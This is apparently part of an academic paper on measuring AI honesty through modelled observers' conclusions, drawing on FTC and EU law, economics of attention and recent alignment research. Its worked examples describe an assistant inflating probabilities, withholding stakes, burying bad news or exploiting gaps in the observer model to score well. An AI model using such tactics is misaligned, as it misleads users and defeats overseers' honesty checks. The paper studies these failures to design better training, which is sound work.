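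The FTC accepts that a reasonable consumer may glance only at a headline, in which case accurate text below it may not correct a false impression. In an earlier case about a contest, though, the text did correct the headline, because people had to read it to enter. A developer could likewise match the observer model's attention to what the setting demands. A person about to sign a contract will usually read more of the text than someone who gets an alert on her phone.

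When a seller targets a group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group. It would judge a supposed cure marketed to terminally ill people by its effect on them, because they may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims, and a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. Applying this standard also requires facts about people. The FTC often infers an advertisement's meaning from the advertisement itself, but it also uses surveys and consumer testimony. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers took them for the handmade work of Alaska Natives.

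The European Union's Directive 2005/29 on unfair commercial practices uses an "average consumer" who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Courts take social, cultural and linguistic factors into account, and if a seller targets a group, they consider the average member of that group. Under the directive, this is not a statistical test, and national courts must use their own judgement.

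An Italian court recently asked the EU Court of Justice whether the average consumer is the perfectly rational person of classical economics or someone with bounded rationality. The case concerned the Italian bank Compass Banca, which from 2015 to 2018 offered optional insurance to people taking out personal loans. The insurance covered events unrelated to the loan, but customers signed both contracts at the same time. Italy's competition authority found that many customers believed they had to take both. It asked the bank to leave seven days between the two signatures, and fined it €4.7 million when it refused.

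In *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024*, which advises the Court before it rules but does not bind it, Emiliou (2024) points out that a consumer who gathers all the relevant information and processes it rationally would be less affected by how the bank presented the offers. An ideal observer is the extreme case of such a consumer. Emiliou concludes that the average consumer can have bounded rationality in some situations.

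The Court's ruling of November 2024 avoided both economic terms but allowed national courts to consider cognitive biases. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) explain in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* that the average consumer is neither perfectly rational nor "very credulous or naïve". A possible bias does not make a practice unfair unless it is established that the practice would materially distort the average consumer's behaviour in the particular circumstances. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on the ruling, notes that the Court also mentioned circumstances other than bias: loan applicants are usually in need, the contracts were complex, the two offers came together, and customers had little time to decide.

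Commentators disagree about how much the ruling changed. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, reads it as allowing a different approach to constructing the average consumer. Hinrichs and De Hert call it a very cautious adaptation with a rather high threshold, and they expect national courts to diverge. They also mention scholars who would treat vulnerability as something everyone experiences, particularly online, where companies can detect or even create it.

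*Who is the average consumer?* argues that courts shouldn't reduce the standard to a prediction of how people behave, even with help from behavioural science or AI. On this view, a judge who decides what the average consumer would notice is also deciding how much protection people deserve. The same objection applies to any developer who hopes to settle whom an observer model should represent by fitting it to enough data. Data on what people conclude after reading for ten seconds can't show whether they should have read for longer.

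The main weakness of the reasonable-person standard for training is its vagueness. A court can decide one dispute at a time and give reasons, but a training run needs scores for tens of thousands of messages. Also, if the score ignores unreasonable misreadings, an agent is not penalized for exploiting them. The FTC partly solves this problem by presuming that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended to convey it. A developer who copied this rule would again need evidence of what the agent intended.

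### The same person with more time and information

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) argues that AI systems should meet stricter standards than people do. People tolerate mild deception from one another partly because their abilities are roughly equal, which limits how much they can take advantage of each other. An AI system may be more persuasive and can tailor messages to millions of people at once.

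His standard compares what a person believes about a question after reading a message with what she would believe under "semi-ideal conditions". Under these conditions, she has seen all the available information relevant to the question and has had enough time to think, given its difficulty. Information is "available" if humanity as a whole has access to it, for example on the public internet. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from the ones she would endorse under those conditions.

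She is still not an ideal observer. She has only public information and limited time, and she may misunderstand what she reads or reason badly about it. Tarsney doesn't idealize her further because researchers should be able to put real people in roughly these conditions and find out what they believe.

Suppose a patient gives a treatment a 50% chance of working, and would raise that to 70% after reading the public evidence and thinking about it. By simple distance, a message deceives her if it moves her estimate below 50% or above 90%, since either leaves her further from 70% than she began. For the general case, Tarsney suggests measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which would lower the upper limit here to about 86%.

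In the conclusion score, the better-informed patient would replace the correct answer, y, but she should not replace the observer, f. If she replaced f, "the smaller prime factor of 8,633" would score as well as "Locker 89", just as it does with an ideal observer. Tarsney's standard therefore still needs a model of what the person concludes from the message in her actual circumstances.

Tarsney uses a person's own considered view as the standard, rather than the truth, to avoid paternalism. A system that promotes whatever belief the evidence supports might hide evidence of vaccine side effects so that an irrational reader goes on believing, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. Someone would also have to decide what the evidence supports. Tarsney argues that, on controversial questions, this would amount to training AI systems to promote the beliefs of their developers or regulators.

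This argument is strongest when informed people disagree. It is weaker for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a parcel will arrive by Friday, where the considered view can be a worse standard than the truth. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that it will, but a customer who started at 50% would settle on 40% after a day's reading. An accurate message that brings her to 70% moves her away from her considered view, so it counts as deceptive. The restriction to public information also causes trouble. If the shop's private tracking system shows a delay, a literal reading of the standard could count telling the customer as deceptive, because public information alone would have left her more optimistic. Adding the agent's own information to what she has seen would fix this.

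To apply the standard directly, researchers would have to find out what people believe before the message, after it, and under conditions close to semi-ideal. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single AI model, and developers can easily produce many variants of each model. He suggests collecting this data about once per generation of AI systems and using it to train a separate system that adds context to misleading messages.

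### A model of each user

If the medicine system knew who was reading, it could copy that person's limits, sending technical notices to experts and plain ones to novices. The average loss would fall to 0.072, lower than with either notice alone, and novices would do as well as they do under the worst-case rule. The model could also include what the person already believes.

It would also change what people can fairly expect of the speaker. An advertiser addressing millions of people can't prevent every misunderstanding, but an assistant talking to someone who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark can correct her in a sentence.

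Collman argues that an agent without a good model of a user can't in general avoid misleading her, so a standard can't require it to. But a highly capable agent with a good model can also predict which falsehoods she would catch, and tell her only the ones she would miss.

Suppose 2 of every 100 users check everything an agent tells them and the rest check nothing. The agent gains 1 point for each falsehood that goes unnoticed and loses 100 for each one a user catches. If it can't tell which users check, misleading a user earns it 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02 points on average, so it does better to tell the truth. If it can tell, it can mislead only the 98 who never check and gain 98 points without risk. The follow-up questions that Evans and colleagues propose have the same weakness, because the agent could predict who will ask them.

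The second half of the dilemma assumes that the agent gains something by misleading people. Collman expects this to be the usual case, because on most tasks misleading users will sometimes improve performance. The dilemma is most serious when only the user checks the agent's honesty. If auditors examine conversations chosen at random, knowing the user doesn't help the agent predict which ones they will see. Collman considers questioning by specialists during an AI system's certification more promising than questioning by ordinary users after its release.

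A developer can also limit what the agent knows. The medicine system gets its entire improvement, from 0.100 to 0.072, by learning whether a reader is an expert or a novice, and the reader could tell it that directly. Her answer would reveal much less about her than a history of her conversations. It would still help a dishonest agent, because a novice is less likely to notice a mistake.

### Several observers at once

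When one message goes to many people, or the agent shouldn't know who is reading, a developer can score the message against a set of observers. Suppose the medicine system can also write a combined notice, with a plain answer followed by technical detail. Experts have to search for the detail and some novices get lost in it, so each group does slightly worse than with its own notice. "Largest regret" is the most that either group loses compared with its best notice.

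| Notice | Experts | Novices | Average, if 80% are experts | Worse-off group | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Plain | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.128 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Combined | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.092 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The combined notice has the lowest average loss and the smallest regret, while the plain one is still best under the worst-case rule. A developer could also follow a rule closer to the FTC's by rejecting any notice that leaves a significant group of reasonable readers with less accurate beliefs than they started with, then choosing the one with the lowest average loss from the rest. If the novices start at 50%, the developer would reject the technical notice and choose the combined one. This rule counts misleading a person as worse than informing her less fully, which seems right for a notice that everyone receives. But the developer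 still has to decide which readers are reasonable and how many of them make a significant group.

A set of observers is useful only if it represents the real readers well enough. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) study the related problem of learning what a person wants from her feedback when she may be wrong about what an AI system did. They describe an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand. The viewers sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they approved of the wrong behaviour. A developer who knew what the viewers believed could infer that they meant to approve of grasping.

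In their theory, a person's feedback on an observation o is

$$G_O(o)=\sum_{\omega}\epsilon(o)(\omega)\,R(\omega)$$

where ω runs over the features she cares about, ε(o)(ω) is how far she believes a feature is present, and R(ω) is how much she values it. If the developer knows ε, she can work backwards from the feedback to the values, though some ambiguity may remain. Suppose a person believes that every program she sees is both correct and readable, and gives each one 5 points. The two features are worth 5 points together, but her feedback doesn't show how much each is worth. If she then gives 2 points to a program she considers correct but unreadable, correctness must be worth 2 and readability 3. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no ambiguity remains about how she would value any behaviour that is possible.

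Developers rarely know exactly which features a person uses. Lang and Forré therefore define a weaker requirement, called covering. One belief model covers another if it can represent all the values and feedback that are compatible with the other. They prove that a complete covering model can replace the true one when inferring values. Suppose someone judges programs by tidiness, which for her is brevity plus the amount of commentary. A model that tracks brevity and commentary separately can cover hers, because her tidiness is their sum, but a model that tracks only tidiness can't cover the model of someone who values commentary alone. More generally, covering holds if a linear formula translates the model's features into the person's in a way that fits her beliefs about what she observes.

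Lang and Forré's theorem doesn't guarantee an accurate honesty score, because they use beliefs to work out what a person values, whereas an honesty score needs to predict the beliefs themselves. Their work still suggests that an observer model should make at least as many distinctions as readers do, and that developers should fit it on messages varied enough to tell different kinds of reader apart.

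A simpler guarantee does apply to a set of observers. If a real reader's conclusions always match those of one observer in the set, her loss can't exceed the highest loss in the set. The same holds if her conclusions are a fixed weighted average of the observers' conclusions. Let wᵢ be the weights, which are not negative and add up to 1, and let Lᵢ(z) be observer i's expected loss from message z. Under either the Brier or the log rule, the reader's loss L(z) satisfies

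$$L(z)\le\sum_i w_iL_i(z)\le\max_i L_i(z)$$

because both losses are convex, meaning that the loss from an average of several conclusions is never more than the average of their losses.

The parcel has a 60% chance of arriving, and two observers read "It should arrive" as 50% and 90%. Their expected losses are 0.25 and 0.33. A customer who reads it as 70% falls between them, and her loss of 0.25 is within the limit. A customer who reads it as 95% falls outside the set, and her loss is 0.36. Adding an observer at 95% would extend the guarantee to her, but an agent trained on the worst loss would then choose its words for that observer. The further a developer extends the set, the more the agent writes for unusual readers and the less well it serves everyone else.

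## When the score rewards withholding or misstating

The conclusion score can reward dishonesty even when the developer has chosen the right observer and modelled her correctly, and the agent only wants her to reach an accurate conclusion. Some observers get closer to the truth after hearing a false statement than a true one, and others get closer when the agent withholds something they would have wanted to know.

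### A false number that leaves an accurate belief

The shop's AI assistant thinks a parcel is 70% likely to arrive by Friday, and its estimate is sound. The customer has seen too many optimistic delivery estimates, so she moves any probability she reads halfway to 50%:

| Assistant writes | Customer concludes | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| "70%" | 60% | 0.2200 |
| "80%" | 65% | 0.2125 |
| "90%" | 70% | 0.2100 |
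| "100%" | 75% | 0.2125 |

The assistant does best by writing "90%". If it believes the probability is p, and p is from 25% to 75%, its best statement is 2p − 0.5. Above 75%, it does best to promise that the parcel will arrive, because no statement can raise this customer's estimate above 75%.

The argument that "90%" is dishonest runs as follows:

1. By writing "90%", the assistant asserts that it puts the chance at 90%.
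2. It actually puts the chance at 70%.
3. An agent that asserts something it doesn't believe is dishonest, even if it means well.
4. So the assistant is dishonest.

The argument that "90%" is only fluent communication starts from a different view of assertion:

1. What the assistant asserts with a phrase depends on what its listener takes the phrase to mean.
2. This customer takes "90%" to mean 70%.
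3. The assistant puts the chance at 70%.
4. So it asserts what it believes.

People adapt their words to their listeners without lying. A British receptionist may tell an American guest that his room is on the second floor, although she would call it the first. Similarly, calling a nine-minute walk "ten minutes" misleads nobody who knows how people use round numbers.

Whether "90%" works like "second floor" depends on why the customer discounts it. If she thinks that assistants routinely exaggerate, she takes this one to believe 70%, which it does, and the two share a code. If she instead thinks that the assistant means what it writes but is overconfident, she falsely believes that it puts the chance at 90%. Her conclusion about the parcel is 70% either way, and the score depends only on that conclusion, so the score is the same whether the assistant used a shared code or lied.

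If it is a lie, it also sustains her distrust. If the assistant had written "70%" for a year, she might have noticed that 70% of those parcels arrived and stopped discounting. When it writes "90%" and 70% arrive, she sees that she was right to discount. The lie can harm other readers too. A neighbour who sees the message and takes it literally has an expected loss of 0.25, the same as if he had guessed 50%.

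Teachers sometimes say false things to help students towards the truth. Jackson's *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?* classes teaching Newtonian physics before quantum mechanics as deception for the student's benefit. But students generally know that introductory courses simplify, and a later course can correct what they learned. The customer who thinks the assistant is overconfident doesn't know that it inflates its numbers, and nothing later corrects her.

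A developer could add a question about the agent to the question set: "What probability does the assistant itself give?" If the assistant writes "90%" to the customer who thinks it overconfident, the customer's answer to this question is off by 20 points. If both questions count equally and the score uses squared distances, the assistant does best by writing "74%". The added question reduces the misstatement from 20 points to 4 but doesn't remove it, because each point the assistant adds still makes the customer's answer about the parcel a little more accurate.

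### Leaving out how much is at stake

Emmons and colleagues give an example in which an assistant that shares a user's goals does better by telling her less. She has to choose between two settings for a computer command she is about to run. One is worth nothing to her, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the manual page, which gives both values, or a summary, which identifies only the better setting. If she sees the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 on average.

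She chooses noisily, so she picks the better setting more reliably when the gap between the two is larger. With λ = 1, the results are:

| What she reads | Value of the better setting, as she sees it | Chance that she picks it | Average value she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 98% | 3.93 |
| Manual page, small gap | 1 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Manual page, large gap | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual page, average | | 87% | 3.86 |

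Emmons and colleagues explain that the manual page is more complicated and therefore easier to misread. But the noisy-choice model ignores difficulty, so the summary does better only because it hides when little is at stake. The person choosing is careless when she knows the gap is 1, but when she doesn't know the gap, she takes as much care as she would for a gap of 4.

The advantage also depends on the numbers. With the same values but much noisier choices (λ = 0.1), she gets 2.60 on average from the manual page and 2.39 from the summary. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every λ above zero, the best assistant in some situation has to withhold information from a noisy chooser, even though neither of them knows anything the other can't see. Their proof doesn't show how common such situations are.

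In one of their simulations, a user picked one of five products after an assistant had hidden some of them. Each product had two qualities. The user could see one quality for all five products, and the assistant could see the other for only two of them. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding as many products as it could, which amounted to choosing for her, although it knew less about the products than she did. A score based on a user's decisions can therefore reward an agent for taking those decisions away from the user.

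### When hiding things is and isn't necessary

An assistant may need to hide things for reasons other than noise. Emmons and colleagues say that an assistant's action interferes with a person's observations if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but gave her a more informative view. One view is more informative than another if someone who didn't know the facts could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it.

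If the user chooses optimally and the assistant has no private information, the assistant never needs to interfere with what the user observes. For example, suppose an assistant installs software with a 50% chance of success. The user can then run an experiment that gains 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log of the installation, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so she doesn't run it. With a log, she runs it only when the installation worked and gains 0.5 on average. The assistant should therefore switch the log on, even though doing so exposes its failures.

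Private information can give an assistant a reason to interfere with what its user sees. Suppose a user asks for a list of a program's versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software. If it can't send her a message but can remove entries from the list, its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. The assistant has no need to interfere if it can send her unlimited messages that take no time or effort. Real messages take time and effort to read, so Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to persist in practice.

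Whether removing those entries hides anything depends on what she knows about the assistant. From the shorter list alone, she learns less about what is available. But if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can tell from the shorter list which ones will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never has to interfere when its policy is judged as a whole, provided the person responds optimally.

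Another of their examples is closer to misstating. A user is choosing between two computers for a job, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant will have to choose for her later, so it wants to know whether she prefers computers built around graphics processors. It disguises one of the two as a graphics machine and watches which one she picks. The assistant shows her an option that doesn't exist, even though it wants only what she wants. If she simply picks her favourite each time, the assistant still needs this trick even when it can send her messages, but not when she can also tell it what she prefers.

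### Why a belief score needs limited attention

A score based on beliefs wouldn't favour the summary of the manual page over the page itself. Both leave the user certain which setting is better, but she learns how much better only from the page. Emmons and colleagues show that a person who knows the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs despite interference, which is why they don't call it deception. Interference does make the person less certain, which a proper scoring rule already penalises.

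A belief score rewards withholding only if the observer learns less from a fuller message. This can happen under rational inattention, where the reader must spend effort to learn. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) consider a well-meaning sender who cares how accurate the reader's decisions are but not how much effort they take. They find that full information is always best when there is only one issue to learn about. With several issues, the sender may do better by withholding some information so that the reader attends to the rest.

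In *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), the same economists, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, work out a simple case in which a teacher decides what to withhold from a student preparing for an exam. Each exam statement is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student answers with a number a between −1 and 1, and loses (a − θ)² if the correct answer is θ. Her best answer is her expected value of θ, so the exam scores her beliefs. She also loses κ times the squared distance between her probabilities before and after studying, which represents the effort of attention.

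Suppose true, false and uncertain statements are equally common and κ is about 0.685. If the teacher provides every answer, it isn't worth the student's while to learn them all. She learns just enough to lean one way, putting two thirds on either "true" or "false" and one third on "uncertain", and answers ⅔ or −⅔. If the teacher instead marks one in eight of the true statements and one in eight of the false ones as uncertain, learning only enough to lean one way becomes less accurate, and careful study is just worthwhile. The student can then rely on every "true" and "false", and goes wrong only on the true and false statements that the teacher marked as uncertain.

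| | Every answer provided | Some answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Attention cost | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Total cost to the student | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Withholding cuts her error by more than half, so an agent that maximised the conclusion score would do it. But she is worse off by her own reckoning, because she uses more attention than the extra accuracy is worth to her. Withholding can't make her better off, whatever the numbers, because it removes some of her options, and someone who chooses the best option for herself can't gain from having fewer.

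When the penalty on attention is higher, with κ between about 0.86 and 1.5, the teacher does best by exaggerating instead of downplaying. It marks every uncertain statement as true, or every one as false.

The student in this model knows the teacher's policy, so these labels don't deceive her. When κ is 0.685, she takes the label "uncertain" to mean an 80% chance that the statement is uncertain. The teacher could therefore write "uncertain, or not covered here" and be sincere without changing what the student learns. If the student took "uncertain" literally, it would deceive her about one in five of the statements labeled that way.

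Lipnowski and colleagues find that full disclosure is always best when there are only two possible answers. In their model, an agent therefore has no reason to withhold information when the question set holds a single yes-or-no question. The incentive to withhold arises when readers have several things to learn and may neglect the ones that matter most.

Their student spends effort to learn about the world. In *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019), the reader instead spends effort to work out what a message says. A sender in this model that can't commit in advance to a way of reporting will exaggerate to an inattentive reader, even if the two want the same thing.

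### Jurors and users

For centuries, common-law courts have withheld evidence for the sake of accuracy. Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. According to Dufraimont's *Evidence Law and the Jury*, the orthodox justification for rules of evidence is that jurors are untrained and lack the competence to weigh the evidence.

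Lester, Persico and Visschers (2012), in *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials*, justify excluding evidence without assuming that jurors make mistakes. A juror has to decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles an hour. She thinks any speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and she loses 100 if her verdict is wrong. She could learn from an easy piece of evidence whether the speed was below 20, and from a harder one whether it was between 10 and 50.

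| Evidence the juror studies | Effort | Wrong verdicts | Her total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 50 |
| Easy | 5 | 30% | 35 |
| Hard | 35 | 10% | 45 |
| Both | 40 | 0% | 40 |

The juror, if left to choose, studies only the easy evidence and gets 30% of verdicts wrong. If the judge excludes the easy evidence, she studies the hard evidence, because 45 is better than 50, and gets only 10% wrong. Lester and colleagues argue that the judge is making the jury work harder for the benefit of everyone else, whose interest in a correct verdict far outweighs the juror's effort, and so is not being paternalistic.

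The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended a broader principle in 1991, which he called epistemic paternalism. In the version that Jackson discusses, someone who controls the evidence another person sees need not provide all of it if withholding some makes that person more likely to believe the truth. Goldman's examples include jurors, and health classes that don't give equal time to drug dealers. An agent that maximises a conclusion score follows this principle whenever withholding evidence raises the score.

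Autonomy matters in Jackson's preferred definition of epistemic paternalism, which is an intentional and significant interference with someone's inquiry, without her consent, for her own epistemic good. A user who asks for a two-line answer has agreed to omissions, but not to the assistant hiding how little is at stake so that she will take more care. Jackson leaves open exactly what a person has to consent to. This example suggests that the user would have to agree to the reason for the omission as well as to a short message.

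The jury example also doesn't fit users well. A juror decides someone else's fate, so she owes the accused her attention, but a user choosing a setting mostly affects herself. She is normally entitled to save the effort and accept more mistakes. The case for withholding is stronger when a user's mistake would harm other people, as when a doctor reads an AI-written note about a patient.

Accuracy may also be the wrong measure of her epistemic good. *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* is broadly sympathetic to Goldman, but argues that a proper assessment must consider the special value of certain epistemic standings as well as true belief. For example, a person might want to understand a subject, not just have the right answer. A score that only compares her probabilities with the facts gives no credit for understanding that doesn't make those probabilities more accurate.

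Autonomy can't require an agent to include everything, though, because every useful message leaves things out, and an agent that ignored its reader's limits would serve her badly. Whether an omission respects her autonomy depends on why the agent makes it. From the list of versions, the assistant removes entries she has no use for. From the manual page, it removes a fact she could use, because it expects her to respond in a way it thinks unwise. A developer could look for the second kind of omission by asking whether the agent would still leave the fact out if reading it took her no time. The noisy-choice formula includes no penalty for reading time, so the summary's whole advantage comes from how she reacts to the fact.

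### Choosing only among sincere messages

One repair is to make sincerity a condition and use the score only to choose among the messages that meet it. Let b be the agent's probabilities and M(b) the set of messages in which every assertion matches them. The agent then sends

$$z^*=\arg\max_{z\in M(b)}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim b}\big[S(f(x,z),y)\big]$$

This rules out saying "90%". In the parcel example, saying "70%" instead adds only 0.01 to the Brier loss. A misstatement to this customer can reduce the loss by at most about 0.02, when the assistant believes 83%. A different sincere message may even avoid the added loss. If the assistant has the record to support it, it can sincerely say "Of the last 100 parcels like yours, 70 came on time", and a customer who distrusts stated probabilities may still trust a count. The score would favour such a message, so it is still useful within the constraint.

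AI developers' published rules for their models already contain such a constraint. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models rules out lies, including white lies, and false impressions deliberately created through true statements or selective framing. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model by default shouldn't mislead users by making intentionally untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. Both sets of rules cover what a model says and what it leads people to believe, but in the parcel example the false statement produces the more accurate belief. Anthropic's ban on white lies would still rule out saying "90%". OpenAI's wording treats untrue statements as a way of misleading people, so it applies less clearly to this case.

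A sincerity condition needs a standard for what words mean. If the standard is whatever this observer understands, the assistant can defend "90%" as a code. For the condition to work, words must keep their ordinary meaning unless the assistant and the reader have both accepted another. Rounding is still sincere under this rule, and so is a lesson in Newtonian physics that the teacher introduces as an approximation.

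The condition also does little to prevent selective reporting. The assistant could write "70%" and add that the van left the depot early, without mentioning that snow is on the way. If this raises the customer's estimate from 60% to 70%, the message is sincere and gets the best possible score. Training under the condition would therefore push the agent from false statements towards slanted ones. A developer also can't enforce the condition without a way to find out what the agent believes, the same difficulty that led Evans and colleagues to reject sincerity rules.

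### Disclosing the method

Another fix is to allow a method only if it would still work after the agent told the observer about it. This test distinguishes the two interpretations of "90%". If the customer already treats the number as an exaggeration, learning the assistant's rule doesn't change her conclusion, so the method passes. But if she thinks the assistant is overconfident and it admits that "90%" means it believes 70%, she discounts the 70% as well and concludes 60%. The method fails in this case because it worked only when she was wrong about the assistant.

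The test is much weaker against withholding. The student in the exam example knows exactly how the teacher marks statements, and the marking still works. Jurors can know that judges exclude evidence without learning what it was. The user choosing a setting could know that summaries never mention the stakes and would still expect a gap of 4. This kind of withholding depends on people lacking a fact, so it works even when they understand the agent. Disclosure does let people object, and a developer could let them switch the practice off, which is closer to consent than anything the conclusion score provides.

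### Keeping the full material available

The agent could also give its preferred message and provide everything else on request. This works well for the manual page, since a user who is content with the summary keeps its small advantage, and one who wants to know the stakes can ask for them.

With limited attention, it can undo the whole benefit. If the student can get the full set of answers, she studies them lazily again, and her average error returns to 0.22. The juror likewise goes back to the easy evidence. In both examples, withholding helped only by removing an option the person preferred. A small obstacle might preserve the gain, since the student's total cost is only about 0.07 lower with the full answers, and she wouldn't get them if the obstacle added more than that. But an agent that adds obstacles to keep people from material they prefer is effectively withholding it.

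Making information available may also help little if the material is too long or difficult to use. *Attention Manipulation* (2017), which studies disclosure by firms, finds that full disclosure policies can backfire. Requiring easy-to-understand product information can still fail to help consumers, because firms respond by making the products more complex, which can cancel all the gains. Firms may profit from customers' confusion, while an agent seeking accurate conclusions would not, so the result is a warning about agents with other goals.

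Losing the benefit of withholding seems acceptable for most users, because they give up only accuracy they had decided was not worth the effort. An agent can still influence what they notice by putting the important things first. Jackson cites researchers who argue that this improves patients' choices between treatments. She also counts controlling the order of evidence as a possible form of epistemic paternalism, but it leaves the patient free to read on.

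## How an agent can exploit the gap between the model and real people

The customer who moves every estimate halfway to 50% ends up with an accurate belief when the assistant writes "90%" for a 70% chance. Now suppose the developer was wrong about her. The observer model halves estimates, but real customers take them at face value. The size of this mismatch, for a message z, is the expected score under the observer model minus the expected score under real people:

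$$\Delta(z)=\mathbb{E}\big[S(f_{\text{model}}(x,z),y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[S(f_{\text{people}}(x,z),y)\big]$$

With the Brier rule, this is people's expected loss minus the observer model's. It is positive when the model's conclusion is more accurate than people's.

| Assistant writes | Model concludes | Model's loss | People conclude | People's loss | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "70%" | 60% | 0.2200 | 70% | 0.2100 | −0.0100 |
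| "80%" | 65% | 0.2125 | 80% | 0.2200 | 0.0075 |
| "90%" | 70% | 0.2100 | 90% | 0.2500 | 0.0400 |
| "100%" | 75% | 0.2125 | 100% | 0.3000 | 0.0875 |

Training uses only the observer model's loss, so the assistant learns to write "90%". Customers then have an excess loss of 0.04, whereas they would have had none with "70%". A developer who watched only the training score would see it improve by 0.01.

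### Why training finds the gap

The training score is the score real people would produce plus the mismatch. A message can therefore score well because it informs people or because the mismatch is large, and training rewards both equally.

An agent can exploit the gap even if the observer model is right on average. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 messages and keeps the one with the highest training score, which is the real score plus a mismatch. Suppose also that the real scores and mismatches are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation, and that the average mismatch is zero. On average, the chosen draft's training score will be about 4.6 of those standard deviations above the mean, and half of that lead will be mismatch. For the same reason, winning bidders at auctions tend to have overestimated the value of what they bought.

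A proper scoring rule limits the damage to the training score, because the observer model's expected score can't exceed what the agent's information allows. But when the agent's message reaches this limit, the mismatch equals all of people's avoidable loss. The message "90%" does this, and both values are 0.04.

Training can also make a rare error common. If the reward penalizes drifting from the original agent, as the β term does in Band and colleagues' reward, the best policy gives each message its original probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original agent used a certain phrase in 1 of every 1,000 messages, and the phrase raises the training score by 2 points but gives people no information. If β is 0.25, the trained agent uses it in about 75% of its messages. The observer model's average error is 0.002 points on the original agent's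 messages, which a developer could easily dismiss, but about 1.5 points on the trained agent's.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for learned rewards in general. A learned reward may have a low error on test data and still produce an agent that performs far below the best possible one, mainly because training the agent changes which situations and actions come up. The paper proves that a sufficiently low expected error on test data guarantees good performance even in the worst case, but the error of 0.002 in the rare-phrase example was not low enough.

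### A model that reads better than people

Suppose a parcel has a 10% chance of arriving by Friday because customs officers are holding it. The assistant sends the customer a 40-line update that mentions customs on line 31. The observer model processes all 40 lines and outputs 10%, but the customer reads just the opening and her estimate stays at 60%. Her expected loss is 0.34, and the model's is 0.09.

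As with an ideal observer, training gives the assistant no reason to write "Customs is holding your parcel" instead. If the developer also rewards sales, the assistant has a reason to make the bad news hard to find. Even without that reward, a broad question set can lead it to do the same, because 40 lines cover more of the questions than one.

Language models playing the observer seem prone to this kind of error. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), a paper on writing science news that readers learn from, describes "hyper-accuracy distortion", in which a model told to act like an average student may still infer the right answer from the wording and ends up more accurate and less uncertain than human readers.

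*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compares simulated students with real ones. The real students answered 68.7% of questions correctly on average, while students simulated by the most capable models approached 98%. More capable models imitated the students less well. On one measure, the spread of the leading models' scores differed from that of real students by 0.634 to 0.773, compared with 0.006 for a separate group of real students. A weak baseline averaged 37.8% but came significantly closer on this measure, at 0.518, because its scores varied more.

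These figures come from tests of knowledge, and reading a message from an AI system is a different task. But attention seems to be a problem too. *StudentSim* (2026) cites a study in which instructors found simulated students overly attentive and too sophisticated in their language. An observer model with these faults would notice line 31.

A developer may not spot the problem by reading the simulated observer's answers. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' predictions with a large set of human decisions. The models' implicit picture of people was more rational than people's actual behavior, but it matched how people expect others to behave. A simulated customer who reads carefully and reasons well may therefore seem realistic to the developer.

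### A model that is more sceptical or less able

The halving model is more sceptical than real customers, so an assistant scores better by exaggerating. A less able model can have the same effect. If a small language model assigns 50% to "probably" and 70% to "almost certainly", an assistant whose own estimate is 70% learns to write "almost certainly". Customers who take this to mean 95% then have an excess loss of 0.0625.

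The opposite mistake does less harm. Suppose the observer model takes stated probabilities at face value, but real customers halve their distance from 50%. The assistant writes "70%", which is the probability it believes, and customers conclude 60%. The excess loss is 0.01, a quarter of what it was when the model was too sceptical.

The same model can overestimate a person's abilities in some ways and underestimate them in others. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) classifies the mistakes of simulated young learners, distinguishing over-competence from under-competence. An over-competent learner might use a method its profile rules out, or recognise a misconception it was supposed to hold. An under-competent one fails to show knowledge that its profile includes. An agent trained against an observer with both faults could learn to bury some facts and overstate others.

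### Cues that people don't notice or don't follow

An observer model may reach the right conclusion for a reason that wouldn't persuade a person. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested seven language models that were simulating students with specific misconceptions. A realistic student should change her answer when the feedback addresses her misconception and otherwise mostly keep it. The simulated students changed their answers at high and nearly equal rates whatever feedback they got.

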